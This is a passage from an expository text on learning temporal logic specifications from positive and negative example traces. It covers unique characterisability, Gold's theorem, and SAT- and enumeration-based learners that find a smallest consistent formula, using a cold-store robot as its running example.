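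Whether the choice between such rivals matters depends on why the situation is missing from the demonstration. In the taxi simulator, either formula works as long as nobody uses it outside the simulator. In the cold store, the robot just didn't dock during the three recorded steps. It may still dock at step four, and a controller built from G(q → ¬p) would then open the door.

### The version space

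The version space is the set of all formulas in a chosen class that are consistent with the sample. New examples can only shrink it. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that a learner can describe this set by its edges, the strictest and weakest formulas that fit, because every formula of the class between them also fits. In the class of thirteen, the strict edge after p p p consists of XXp, XGp and Gp, and the weak edge is Fp. The negative example p p ∅ changes only the weak edge, which becomes XXp and FGp. After ∅ p p, both edges are Gp.

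In the class of thirteen, the three labels used above decide all five unlabelled traces, but in the full logic they decide none. There are eight traces of three letters over one proposition, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into correct and incorrect ones, and the full logic has a formula for each division. The three labels leave 2⁵ = 32 of these divisions. Of these, 16 accept p ∅ p and 16 reject it, and the same holds for each of the other four unlabelled traces. The textbook uses the term restriction bias for limiting which hypotheses are allowed, and preference bias for allowing them all but ranking some above others. A learner needs at least one of these biases to generalise.

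A restricted class can also leave out the correct formula. If p p p ∅ is labeled correct next, Gp is no longer consistent and the version space of the small class is empty. The label may be a mistake, or the robot may have been following p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp, which the class doesn't contain, and the empty version space doesn't show which.

Larger classes make this failure less likely but contain many more rivals. Take formulas built from X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, with p and ¬p each counting as one node. With m propositions there are a(1) = 2m formulas of size 1, and

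a(k+1) = 3·a(k) + 2·(a(1)·a(k−1) + a(2)·a(k−2) + … + a(k−1)·a(1)).

The first term puts X, F or G in front of a formula of size k, and the second joins two smaller formulas with ∧ or ∨.

| Propositions | Size 3 | Size 5 | Size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 658 | 119,118 |
| 2 | 68 | 2,564 | 870,924 |
| 3 | 126 | 6,102 | 3,102,138 |

With m propositions, each further node multiplies the count by a factor that approaches 3 + 4√m as formulas grow. For one proposition the factor is 7, which matches Raha and colleagues' growth rate. The size bound therefore affects the count more than the number of propositions does, although adding propositions also raises the factor. Roy and Huang's learner, which also uses U and → but limits nesting, generated up to 5.1 million formulas over three propositions with a size bound of 8. In a single run with a bound of 9, it generated 31.4 million.

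These figures count formulas as written, before any example has ruled one out, and many of the formulas are equivalent. They still give an idea of how many rivals remain after a few short traces. If a class contains the negation of each of its formulas, a single labelled trace rules out half of the class, because exactly one of φ and ¬φ is true on the trace.

A learner that needs only one consistent formula doesn't have to store most of its candidates. Bathie and colleagues record the steps of each example at which a formula is true, and keep one formula for each distinct record. On p p p the thirteen formulas have only four distinct records. Seven of them, including p, Fp, Gp and FGp, are true at all three steps. Xp, XFp, XGp and FXp are true at the first two, XXp only at the first, and GXp at none. A learner that reaches p before Gp will keep p and drop Gp as a duplicate. This is safe if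 any formula that fits the sample will do, but p is true and Gp is false on every run in which the door is closed at the start and opens later.

Even the formulas left after this merging often classify the examples identically. In 780 learning tasks, Bathie and colleagues counted the remaining formulas of up to eight nodes and the distinct classifications of the examples that those formulas produced. On average there were 3.5 times as many formulas as classifications, and in one task 48 times as many.

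## When a finite set of examples can single out one formula

In the class of thirteen formulas, only those equivalent to Gp are consistent with the positive trace p p p and the negative traces p p ∅ and ∅ p p. This sample therefore uniquely characterises Gp within that class. A finite sample S uniquely characterises a formula φ within a class if φ is consistent with S and every formula in the class that is consistent with S is equivalent to φ. Learning theorists also call S a teaching set. If a teacher provides S, any learner that searches the class and returns a consistent formula will return φ or an equivalent, whatever its preferences.

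Whether a sample singles out one formula depends on the class of formulas allowed as well as on the sample. Ten Cate and colleagues illustrate this with their small sample for p ∧ Xp, in which p p is positive and ∅ p and p ∅ are negative. If the class contains only formulas built from p, q, X and ∧, each formula is a conjunction of conditions on single steps, such as Xp or XXq. Only the conditions p and Xp hold on the positive trace, and each negative trace satisfies just one of them, so the formula must include both and only p ∧ Xp fits. If the class also allows ∨, then (p ∧ Xp) ∨ q fits too, because q never holds in the sample. Enlarging a class can therefore make a unique characterisation non-unique, but it can never make a non-unique one unique.

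Every formula in a finite class has a unique characterisation, because a sample can include one trace to rule out each of the other languages. This is harder in infinite classes, where a finite sample has to rule out infinitely many alternatives.

### Rivals that differ only beyond the longest trace

Gp ∨ XXXp agrees with Gp on every trace of up to three letters, so those traces cannot distinguish the two formulas. The same problem arises even for the formula p in a class whose only operators are X and ∨. Write Xⁿp for p with n copies of X in front, and let N be the length of the longest trace in a finite sample that p fits. Xᴺp is false on every trace in the sample, so p ∨ Xᴺp fits too. The two formulas are not equivalent, because only p ∨ Xᴺp is true on a trace where the door is open for N steps and closed at the next one. Labelling that trace negative rules out p ∨ Xᴺp but not p ∨ Xᴺ⁺¹p.

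In full LTLf, no formula can be uniquely characterised by a finite set of traces. Suppose φ fits a sample whose longest trace has N letters. Then φ ∨ Xᴺtrue, which accepts every trace with more than N letters, and φ ∧ ¬Xᴺtrue, which rejects every such trace, also fit the sample. Since these two formulas disagree on all longer traces, φ can't be equivalent to both.

Deadlines give a more natural family of alternatives to Fp. "The door is closed within n steps" is the formula p ∨ Xp ∨ … ∨ Xⁿp, which requires a closed door at one of the first n + 1 steps. For any particular n, a trace with the door open for n + 1 steps and then closed for one separates this formula from Fp. But a finite sample can't separate Fp from every deadline. The door is closed at some step in each positive example, so a late enough deadline accepts them all, and every deadline rejects the negative examples because the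 door is never closed in them. For example, an owner who wants the door closed eventually and an owner who wants it closed within an hour could label the same half-hour recordings identically.

### Rivals that nest an operator more deeply

Without X and ∨, a class contains neither of these families, but it can still have rivals that no finite sample rules out. The example comes from Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022), in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, which studies queries about data that change over time. F(p ∧ q) says that at some step the robot is docked with the door closed. Its rivals are

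F(p ∧ Fq), F(p ∧ F(q ∧ Fp)), F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ Fq))), …

Since F means "now or later", any trace with a step where both p and q hold satisfies every formula in the list. F(p ∧ q) therefore implies all the other formulas, and no positive example can rule any of them out.

A negative example for F(p ∧ q) has no step at which p and q hold together. If it has L steps, it cannot satisfy a rival that alternates between p and q with more than L mentions in total. Satisfying the rival would require matching each mention to a step where that proposition holds, with no step earlier than the one before it. Because there are more mentions than steps, two neighbouring mentions, one of p and one of q, would have to share a step, which is impossible. A long enough rival is therefore false on all the negative examples and fits the sample.

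A finite set of examples can single out one formula if the formula's size has a known bound. Fortin and colleagues consider formulas built from X, F and conjunctions whose temporal operators form a single chain. Among those of size at most n, three traces single out F(p ∧ q). The positive traces are {p, q} and ∅ {p, q}. The negative trace repeats {p} {q} n times, which is long enough to satisfy, and so rule out, every competing nested formula of size at most n.

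Another remedy is to replace F with the strict operator F̂, where F̂φ abbreviates XFφ and means that φ holds at some step after the present one. The competing nested formula F̂(p ∧ F̂q) can hold only on traces of at least three steps, so the positive trace ∅ {p, q} rules it out. Among single chains of X and F̂, Fortin and colleagues characterise F̂(p ∧ q) with two positive traces, ∅ {p, q} and ∅ ∅ {p, q}, and two negative traces, ∅ {p} and ∅ {q}.

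### Which operators allow it

Ten Cate and colleagues determine which fragments of linear temporal logic allow every formula in the fragment to be uniquely characterised within it by finite traces. Each fragment consists of all formulas that use only a given selection from the temporal operators U, F, F̂ and X, together with ∧, ∨, ¬, true and false. There are 480 possible selections with at least one temporal operator, and they prove that a selection gives a fragment with this property exactly when it is contained in one of six particular selections.

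| Operators | Example | Why finite samples suffice |
|---|---|---|
| F̂, X, ∧, true | p ∧ Xq ∧ F̂p | a short positive trace rules out all deeply nested formulas and leaves finitely many |
| F, ∨, true, false | p ∨ Fq | the fragment has finitely many languages |
| F, ¬, true, false | Gp | the fragment has finitely many languages |
| F, F̂, X, true | XXFp | a short positive trace rules out all deeply nested formulas and leaves finitely many |
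| X, ¬ | X¬X¬p | traces of each length show where the formula requires a next step |
| F̂, ¬ | F̂F̂p | traces about as long as the nesting is deep settle both the depth and the last proposition |

Gp abbreviates ¬F¬p, so it belongs to the fragment with F and ¬. Two traces single it out there, with p p p positive and p ∅ p negative. The formula p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp belongs to the fragment with F̂, X and ∧. If p is the only proposition, four traces single it out there, with p p p positive and ∅ p p, p ∅ p p and p p ∅ p p negative. Both formulas fit both samples, but none of the six selections has the operators for both. A learner returns one or the other only because its fragment can't express the alternative, so the choice of operators determines in advance whether the robot may open the door at step four.

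By the theorem, every fragment that contains U, or that combines a temporal operator with all the Boolean connectives, has formulas that no finite set of examples can single out. One example in the second kind of fragment is p ∧ ¬p, which no trace satisfies. The formulas p ∧ F¬p, p ∧ F(¬p ∧ Fp) and so on require the door to open and close more and more times. The door changes only a limited number of times in a finite sample, so a long enough formula in this series is false on every trace in the sample, just as p ∧ ¬p is.

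Ten Cate and colleagues state the result for U with two or more propositions, but when U is the only operator it requires at least three. With only p and q, every formula built from U is equivalent to p, q, p U q or q U p, and finitely many examples can distinguish four languages. With a third proposition r, finite sets of examples can no longer single out every formula, but the proof in the full version of the paper does not establish this. It compares (p U q) U r with the rivals p U (q U r), p U (q U (p U (q U r))) and so on, all of which the negative trace {p} {r} rules out. A valid counterexample is (p U q) U (p U r). This formula requires p or q at every step until r holds, while each of its rivals also limits how often the run may switch between p and q. Each positive example switches only finitely often, so for any finite set of examples, a rival with a high enough limit also fits.

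Even adding the constant false to a fragment that contains X can prevent a finite set of examples from singling out one formula. The fragment then contains false and, for every n, Xⁿp, which agrees with false on every trace with at most n letters. Fortin and colleagues included false in their version of the first selection in the table, but ten Cate and colleagues point out that the proof works only without it.

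The six fragments are too weak for most specifications. The service robot's formula, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), needs U, negation and implication, so it lies outside all of them.

### What infinite words add

A single lasso can rule out formulas that would otherwise take infinitely many finite traces to rule out. If p means that the door is closed, the lasso (∅, p) describes a door that is open at the first step and closed forever after. On this word p is false, but p ∨ Xⁿp is true for every n ≥ 1. Using the lasso as a negative example therefore rules out every formula p ∨ Xⁿp and leaves p.

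Ten Cate and colleagues prove that, with infinite words as examples, every formula built from X, ∧, ∨, true and false has a unique characterisation among such formulas. The proof relies on the absence of negation. If a formula of this kind is true on a word, it stays true when more propositions hold at some of the steps. For p ∧ Xp ∧ XXp, with p as the only proposition, four lassos are enough:

- (p p p, ∅), positive
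- (∅, p), negative
- (p ∅, p), negative
- (p p ∅, p), negative

In the positive lasso, the door is closed only at the three steps where the formula requires it. Every other word that satisfies the formula has the door closed at those steps and perhaps at others, so any consistent formula in the fragment must also be true on that word. Each negative lasso has the door open at one required step and closed everywhere else. Every word that violates the formula has the door open at a required step, so wherever the door is closed in that word, it is also closed in the matching negative lasso. Any consistent formula in the fragment must therefore be false on that word, because if it were true there, it would also be true on the negative lasso.

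The fragment with F and ∧ benefits less. F(p ∧ q) now has a unique characterisation, because the lasso that repeats {p} {q} forever satisfies all its nested rivals and violates F(p ∧ q) itself. But ten Cate and colleagues give a longer formula that still has none. Let r mean "the robot is carrying a load", and take

F(p ∧ q ∧ F(r ∧ F(p ∧ q))).

The formula requires the robot to be docked with the door closed (p ∧ q), then carry a load (r) at that step or later, and then be docked with the door closed again. The rivals replace the first p ∧ q with a long alternation of p and q. On a negative example, steps with p ∧ q and steps with r can't both occur infinitely often, because the original formula would then be true. So after some step ℓ, at least one of the two kinds never occurs again. For a rival to be true on this example, its whole alternation must come before a step with r and a later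 step with p ∧ q, so it must fit into the first ℓ steps. If the alternation is longer than that, p and q must hold together at one of those steps, which would make the original formula true. Since the original formula is false on a negative example, the rival must be false on it too.

A finite sample of infinite words can't distinguish Fp from all of its versions with deadlines either. The door closes at some particular step in every infinite word that satisfies Fp, so a version with a late enough deadline accepts all the positive examples in the sample.

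### Words that continue after an infinite stretch

A single example can separate Fp from every deadline only if the door closes later than every numbered step. Ten Cate and colleagues allow such examples, which are called transfinite words. The notation u^ω means u repeated forever, so in ∅^ω p the door is open for infinitely many steps and then closed at one further step. F now covers all later steps, including those after the infinite stretch, and X still moves forward by one. Fp is true on ∅^ω p, while p ∨ Xp ∨ … ∨ Xⁿp is false for every n, so this one positive example rules out all the deadlines.

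No robot will ever produce ∅^ω p. The word is a compact way to make a claim about all finite delays at once.

With transfinite words as examples, every formula built from F̂, ∧, ∨, true and false has a unique characterisation within that fragment. This extends to formulas with F, because Fφ is equivalent to φ ∨ F̂φ. The same holds with Ĝ ("at every later step") in place of F̂. The cold-store requirement, Gp, is equivalent to p ∧ Ĝp, so it has a unique characterisation in the Ĝ fragment.

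The proof compares words by embedding. One word embeds in another if its steps can be matched, in order, to steps of the other word where at least the same propositions hold. The first steps must match each other, but later steps of the other word may be skipped. If a word satisfies a formula in the F̂ fragment, so does every word it embeds in, because extra steps and extra propositions can't make "eventually" false. Each formula therefore has a finite set of smallest satisfying words, and every other satisfying word has one of them embedded in it. These smallest words serve as the positive examples. For Fp, they are p and ∅ p.

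The negative examples have to be as large as possible, so that every finite or ordinary infinite word that violates the formula embeds in one of them. The formula about the two visits to the dock shows why this calls for transfinite words. A word that violates it falls into at most three stretches:

1. Before the first step with p ∧ q, the steps may contain r, but never p and q together.
2. From the first step with p ∧ q to the last, no step contains r.
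3. After the last such step, r may occur again, but never p and q together.

Each stretch can have any length, so ten Cate and colleagues cover every length with a word that repeats {p, r} {q, r} forever, then {p, q} forever, then {p, r} {q, r} forever. Two variants of this word cover the possible first letters, and together with six short positive traces they characterise the formula.

Even transfinite words don't rescue a fragment with F, X, ∧ and ∨. Compare F(p ∧ q) with the weaker formula

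F(p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ Xp ∧ … ∧ Xⁿp ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹q),

which also accepts a robot that keeps the door closed for n + 1 steps and is docked at the next. A negative example for F(p ∧ q) can rule out only one of these rivals. If it satisfied the rivals for two different values of n, then at the earlier docking step the door would still be closed, and F(p ∧ q) would be true. Finitely many negative examples therefore leave infinitely many rivals.

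If negation is allowed, transfinite examples also fail to single out every formula, even when p is the only proposition and F the only temporal operator. Given a finite set of examples for the formula p, we can choose a number k such that the door doesn't change between open and closed exactly k times in any negative example. The formula "p, or the door changes exactly k times" is then false on every negative example and true on every positive one, so it fits the sample as well as p does. Since full LTL includes negation and F, some of its formulas cannot be uniquely characterised by any finite set of infinite or transfinite words.

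### Patterns in place of single traces

A warehouse manager can't record an infinite delay, but can say "however long the door has been open, the run is fine once the door closes". Ten Cate and colleagues express such statements as schematic examples, which are patterns like ∅*p, where the star means "zero or more times". Each position in a pattern can be a condition, such as p ∧ q, and stars cannot be nested. A formula fits a positive pattern if it is true on every trace that matches, and a negative pattern if it is true on none of them. Hardware engineers already use similar expressions in the specification languages PSL and SVA.

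The pattern ∅*p (any number of empty steps, then p) distinguishes Fp from every formula that sets a deadline for p, using only finite traces. Every matching trace satisfies Fp, but for any n, the trace with n + 1 empty steps before p violates "p within n steps".

Patterns uniquely characterise, over finite traces, every formula built from F̂, ∧, ∨, true and false. Ten Cate and colleagues obtain these patterns by replacing "forever" in the transfinite sample with "any number of times". The replacement is sound for these formulas because every finite trace it produces embeds in the original word. It can fail in full LTL. For example, ¬G(p → Xp) is false on the infinite word p p p …, where every p is followed by another p, but true on a finite trace of p's, because the last step has no successor. Ten Cate and colleagues believe that patterns can't characterise every formula of full LTL over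 finite traces, but nobody has proved this.

Some individual formulas, such as Gp, can be singled out within the whole of LTLf. The positive pattern pp* and the negative pattern true* ¬p true* uniquely characterise it. But every finite trace matches one of the two, so together they define "always" in another notation, and a user who can supply both already knows the specification. Patterns are more useful when a person can judge a few families of runs but couldn't write the whole formula.

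### How large the sample can become

A characterising sample may be too large to be practical. For a formula with m nodes over h propositions, the construction for the F̂ fragment gives at most 2^O(m) positive examples and 2^O(m·2^m) negative ones, if h stays fixed. Each word has a description of size at most O(m·h·2^(m+h)), so the bound on the total size is doubly exponential in m. For ten nodes, m·2^m is 10,240, so with the hidden constants set to 1, the bound on negative examples has more than 3,000 digits.

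Actual samples can be far smaller. For example, nine examples characterise the twelve-node formula about the two visits to the dock. But no efficient method over finite traces can work for every formula. Ten Cate and colleagues cite a proof by Fortin and colleagues that some formulas in the fragment with F̂ and ∧ need samples that grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's size.

### Why positive examples are not enough, even in the limit

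In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for many classes, more demonstrations can't make up for the lack of negative examples, even if the learner can revise its guess after each one.

In Gold's model, as described in the survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a learner receives an endless sequence of positive examples in which every word of the target language appears at least once. After each example, it outputs a hypothesis. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always outputs the same correct hypothesis. There is no limit on how many examples this takes, and the learner need not be able to tell when it has succeeded. To identify a class, one learner must succeed for every language in the class and every order of presentation.

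In *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, Alves (2021) states Gold's result that no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. LTLf defines such a class, because a formula can describe any finite set of traces letter by letter, and infinitely many traces satisfy Gp. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) draws the same conclusion for LTLf and develops practical learners for this setting.

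Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows how the argument applies to any growing chain of languages together with their union. For a chain in the cold store example, let the only proposition be p, meaning that the door is closed, and let φₙ be Gp ∧ ¬Xⁿtrue, which holds when the door is closed at every step and the run lasts at most n steps. The language of φ₁ contains only the trace p, that of φ₂ contains p and p p, and so on. Each language is a proper subset of the next, and their union is the language of Gp. Suppose that some learner can identify Gp and every φₙ.

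1. Show the learner the trace p over and over. This is a complete presentation of φ₁, so at some point the learner must name φ₁ or an equivalent formula.
2. Then show it p and p p in turn. Everything it has seen so far also satisfies φ₂, so if this continued forever, the sequence would be a complete presentation of φ₂. At some point the learner must name φ₂.
3. Continue in the same way. At stage n, show all the traces that satisfy φₙ in rotation, at least once each, until the learner names φₙ.
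4. Join all the stages into one sequence. It contains every trace of closed steps and nothing else, so it is a complete presentation of Gp. But the learner names φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, changing its mind infinitely often, and never settles on Gp.

This contradicts the assumption, so no such learner exists.

Two simple learners show the dilemma. One outputs Gp as soon as it receives p p p and keeps that answer as long as the door stays closed in every demonstration. If the requirement is φ₃, this learner is wrong forever, because no demonstration of φ₃ contradicts Gp. The other always outputs the smallest φₙ that covers the data. It identifies every φₙ, but if the requirement is Gp, it changes its answer with each longer demonstration.

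The argument applies to any rule that turns a finite list of examples into a guess, so giving the learner a better memory or a cleverer preference among formulas doesn't help. Johnson criticises several authors for assuming that Gold's learners are unbiased or test every possible grammar. He also corrects the idea that the theorem makes some individual language too complex to learn. A learner that always answers Gp identifies Gp perfectly, so the difficulty comes from how the languages in the class relate to one another.

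In 1980, Dana Angluin described which classes of languages can be learned from positive examples alone. Roughly, each language in the class needs a telltale, a finite set of its own words that no stricter language in the class contains. Gp has no telltale in LTLf, because any finite set of its traces has a longest member, with n letters, and the stricter formula φₙ accepts the whole set.

The theorem is less of an obstacle with real demonstrators than it sounds. The proof relies on an order of examples chosen to make each learner fail, and there is no reason to expect a robot in a cold store to present examples in that order. With both positive and negative examples, a learner that tries formulas in a fixed order can identify all of LTLf in the limit. Positive examples alone are enough for identification if there is a known limit on the size of the formula. The class then has finitely many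 languages, and a learner that always chooses a strictest formula consistent with the examples will eventually settle on the right one.

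## Choosing the smallest formula that fits

A known limit on the size of the formula leaves only finitely many languages, but an engineer rarely knows such a limit in advance. Under the most common learning rule, which needs no limit, the learner looks for a consistent formula of size 1, then size 2, and so on, and stops at the first size where it finds one.

### Why researchers prefer small formulas

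Without a limit on size, a learner can always return a formula that lists the differences between the positive and negative examples. Neider and Gavran object that this overfits the sample, meaning that it records accidents of the examples instead of a pattern behind them. Such a formula also gets longer as the sample grows. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) puts its size on the order of the square of the number of examples, times the length of the longest one. The formula Gp, by contrast, has two nodes regardless of the number of examples. A short formula that fits a large sample can't list all those differences, so it has probably captured some regularity.

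The other reason for preferring small formulas is readability. Neider and Gavran want to explain a system's behaviour to engineers, and they expect large formulas to be harder to understand. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) similarly appeal to Occam's razor in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*. Neither reason implies that the smallest formula is the one a demonstrator had in mind, although a separate statistical argument links small formulas to fewer errors on new examples.

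The rule does well when the aim is to explain a difference. Neider and Gavran applied it to the leader election protocol of Zookeeper, a program that coordinates servers. In one schedule of messages, all three nodes committed to the same leader, and in another they committed to different ones. The researchers generated 20 orderings of the events in each schedule, with twelve propositions such as recv(2,1), "node 1 receives a message from node 2", and comm(1), "node 1 commits to a leader". The learner returned

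¬recv(2,1) U comm(1),

which means that node 1 committed before it had heard from node 2. This was the actual difference between the schedules. Nobody had a particular formula in mind here, so any short and true difference would have been useful. An owner who wants a controller for the cold store needs more than that, because the formula also has to be right about runs that nobody recorded.

### One satisfiability problem for each size

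Neider and Gavran search with a SAT solver, a program that takes a propositional formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or reports that none exist. For each size n, the learner builds a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula with n distinct subformulas fits the sample.

It starts with n numbered nodes, one for each subformula. Node n stands for the whole formula, and a node's children always have smaller numbers than the node itself, so node 1 has to be a proposition. The solver chooses values for three kinds of variables:

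- x(i, λ) means that node i has the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator;
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) mean that node j is the left or the right child of node i;
- y(i, t, w) means that the subformula at node i is true of the example w from step t on.

One set of constraints ensures that the nodes form a proper formula, with one label on each node and one left and one right child where the operator needs them. A second set encodes the meaning of the operators. If node i is labeled ¬ and its child is node j, then y(i, t, w) must be the opposite of y(j, t, w) at every step t. If node i is labeled X, then y(i, t, w) must equal y(j, t+1, w). Neider and Gavran work with lassos, so at the last stored step X refers to the first step of the repeating block. On finite traces, X is false at the last step. The final constraints require y(n, 1, w) to be true for every positive example and false for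 every negative one.

Suppose the learner is given the positive trace p p p and the negative trace p p ∅. For n = 1, the formula can only be p, which is true on both traces, or q, which is false on both. The solver finds no solution, so the learner moves on to n = 2. The solver can then label node 2 with G and node 1 with p. On p p ∅, node 1 is true at the first two steps and false at the third, so node 2 is false at the first step, as a negative trace requires. On p p p, both nodes are true at every step. The learner reads Gp off the solution and stops.

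The resulting formula is a smallest consistent one because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. The search always ends because the list of differences is a formula of finite size. The difficulty is the size of the propositional problem, which has on the order of n² + n·|S| variables, where |S| is the total number of letters in the sample. Its length grows with n³ and with the cube of each example's length.

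In 2018, Neider and Gavran tested the SAT learner on 192 samples that they generated from common specification patterns, each containing 50 to 5,000 letters in total. The learner frequently ran out of time on samples with more than about 2,000 letters. They therefore added a faster method that runs the SAT learner on small subsets of the examples and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With its default settings, this method finished every sample, taking 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the SAT learner's, although about 70% were the same size and a few were four times as large.

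Camacho and McIlraith's 2019 learner also guarantees a smallest formula. It searches for a kind of automaton instead of a formula, but Neider and Roy consider the resulting SAT problem almost identical to the one for a formula search.

### Enumeration, graphics processors and Boolean set cover

A learner can also build formulas without a solver, starting from the propositions and working up in order of size. It records the steps at which each formula is true and keeps only one formula for each distinct record. It can compute a new formula's record from those of its subformulas with a few fast operations. For X, for example, it shifts the record by one place.

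This method also finds a smallest formula if it finishes, but Bathie and colleagues report that searching much beyond size 8 is impractical, even though the learner discards duplicates.

Scarlet, a tool by Raha and colleagues, handles larger problems by searching a narrower class of formulas. It first generates "directed" formulas, which fix the order in which conditions occur, such as F(o ∧ FXc) for the office and then the container. It then combines these and their mirror images, which use G, with ∧ and ∨. It leaves out U and doesn't nest F and G inside each other. Scarlet may not find the smallest formula, but it can output one early and keep looking for a smaller one.

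Scarlet timed out on 13 of 256 samples with a 900-second limit, while Neider and Gavran's SAT learner timed out on 85. Raha and colleagues disabled the until operator (U) in the SAT learner to make the comparison fair. Scarlet and both of its competitors finished 170 of the samples, and Scarlet's formula was larger on only 20 of these. Across all 170, its formulas had an average size of 3.21, compared with 3.07 for the others.

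In 2024, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger moved the enumeration to a graphics processor (GPU), which carries out many simple operations in parallel. If a sample is too hard, their algorithm splits the positive or the negative examples into two halves, solves each half separately, and joins the resulting formulas with ∨ or ∧. The joined formula always fits, but it may be larger than necessary.

Bolt, a 2025 tool by Bathie and colleagues, enumerates all formulas up to size 8 on an ordinary processor. If none fits, it combines them using only ∧ and ∨. The researchers call this second problem Boolean set cover. Each formula corresponds to the set of examples on which it is true, and the task is to build exactly the set P of positive examples from these sets by unions and intersections, with the smallest total size. For instance, if φ₁ is true on some positive examples and no negative ones, and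 φ₂ and φ₃ are both true on all the other positive examples but never both true on a negative one, then φ₁ ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃) fits.

Bolt solves this problem approximately. It keeps only the 100 combinations of each size that classify the most examples correctly, and splits the sample if that fails. It also drops any formula if another one is no larger and gets at least the same examples right.

The tests used 15,595 tasks with traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps and a time limit of 60 seconds. Bolt solved 14,374 of them in an average of about 2 seconds each, and Scarlet solved 11,468 in about 4 seconds each. Bolt's formulas were on average 1% larger than the smallest formula that any tool found for the same task, and Scarlet's were 15% larger. Nobody knows the true minimum for the harder tasks, so these ratios don't show how far either tool was from it.

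The GPU algorithm couldn't process traces of 64 steps or more. Of the 11,038 tasks it could handle, it solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259. Both took about 2.5 seconds on average. The hardest tasks for Scarlet had one positive trace and many negative traces that differed from it in a few places. Scarlet solved 3 of 500 such tasks, and Bolt solved 304.

| Learner | Method | Guarantees a smallest formula? |
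|---|---|---|
| Neider and Gavran, first method | one SAT problem for each size | yes |
| Neider and Gavran, second method | SAT on small subsets, then a decision tree | no |
| Raha and colleagues | directed formulas, then ∧ and ∨ | no |
| Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger | enumeration on a GPU, splitting hard samples | no |
| Bathie and colleagues | enumeration to size 8, then ∧ and ∨ | only if a formula of size 8 or less fits |

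A task counts as solved in these comparisons if the tool returns any consistent formula within the time limit, even one that isn't equivalent to the formula that generated the labels. Raha and colleagues point out that when researchers draw traces at random and label them with a formula φ, a much smaller formula often separates them too. On such a sample, a learner that correctly finds the smallest consistent formula won't recover φ. Their own generator draws traces from an automaton for φ, which produces samples faster but can't guarantee that φ is the smallest formula that fits.

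### Why no fast exact method is known

Finding a smallest consistent formula is hard, even though finding some consistent formula is easy. Bordais and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide, given positive and negative lassos and a number B, whether a consistent formula with at most B subformulas exists. This means a computer can check a proposed formula quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

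To prove hardness, they translate a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a learning task. An instance of 3-SAT has variables x₁ to xₘ and a list of clauses such as x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, and asks for truth values that satisfy every clause. A compact version of the translation uses two propositions for each variable, xₖ for "the variable is true" and x̄ₖ for "it is false", and sets B = 2m − 1. The examples are:

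- for each variable, a positive word that repeats the letter {xₖ, x̄ₖ} forever;
- for each clause, a positive word that repeats the letter with its three literals forever, such as {x₁, x̄₂, x₃};
- a negative word that repeats ∅ forever.

If some truth values satisfy all the clauses, we can take the proposition that matches each variable's value and join these m propositions with ∨. The resulting formula is true on every positive word and false on the negative one. It has m propositions and m − 1 disjunctions, so its size is 2m − 1.

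Conversely, any consistent formula of size at most 2m − 1 must mention xₖ or x̄ₖ for every k, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish {xₖ, x̄ₖ} forever from ∅ forever. Connecting m propositions takes at least m − 1 two-place operators, so the formula can mention only one proposition from each pair. The formula is true on each clause's word and false on ∅ forever, so each clause's letter must contain a proposition that the formula mentions. Making the k-th variable true if the formula mentions xₖ and false if it mentions x̄ₖ therefore satisfies every clause.

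Every example in this argument repeats a single letter, so the difficulty comes from choosing which propositions to mention, not from time. Removing temporal operators is therefore unlikely to help much, and ten Cate and colleagues cite results that the problem is NP-complete for almost all the standard fragments of LTL. Boolean set cover is also NP-complete, which is why Bolt solves it approximately. These results are for the worst case, and many practical samples are easier.

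### Several formulas can be smallest

Often more than one formula is the smallest that fits. Suppose the trace p p p is a positive example and p ∅ ∅ is a negative one. No formula of size 1 fits, but Xp and Gp both do, and both have size 2. A controller built from Gp keeps the door closed all day, while one built from Xp has to close it only at the second step.

Neider and Gavran mention that several non-equivalent formulas can tie in this way. They leave ranking them to future work and accept whichever one the solver finds. The choice then depends on details of the solver, such as the order in which it tries values. In the enumeration Bathie and colleagues describe, the learner applies the one-place operators in turn and returns the first formula that fits. The owner of the cold store gets Xp if X comes before G in the program's list of operators, and Gp if G comes first.

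Raha and colleagues' waste-collecting robot provides a worse case. Take only the first two traces, h h h h o h c h (positive) and h h h h c h o h h (negative). In a notation without U, no formula with fewer than five nodes separates these traces, and at least three formulas with five nodes do:

- F(o ∧ Fc): the robot visits the office and later the container;
- G(o → Fc): after every visit to the office, the robot visits the container, but it may skip both;
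- XXXXo: the robot is in the office at step five.

Raha and colleagues' formula, F(o ∧ FXc) ∧ G¬w, has ten nodes. XXXXo also fits all four traces, including the two with a wet area, and has only five, so a learner that returns a smallest formula can never return theirs from these traces.

One remedy is to show the user more than one formula. Neider and Gavran's learner can produce more consistent formulas after finding the first. However, these only have to differ in syntax, so the second may be logically equivalent to the first.

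### The answer depends on the notation

With the single demonstration p p p and no negative example, the smallest consistent formula is p, or the constant true if the notation includes it. Neither formula requires the door to stay closed after the first step. Choosing the smallest formula generally has this weakness when all the examples are positive, so researchers have added strictness as a second criterion.

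The learner in the SAT example returns Gp once p p ∅ is added as a negative example, but only because it treats G as a basic operator. LTL needs only the operators ¬, ∨, X and U. In that notation, Neider and Gavran's definitions turn Gp into ¬((p ∨ ¬p) U ¬p). The shorter formula ¬(p U ¬p) is equivalent, because if the door ever opens, it was closed at every step before it first opened. The table gives the sizes in both notations.

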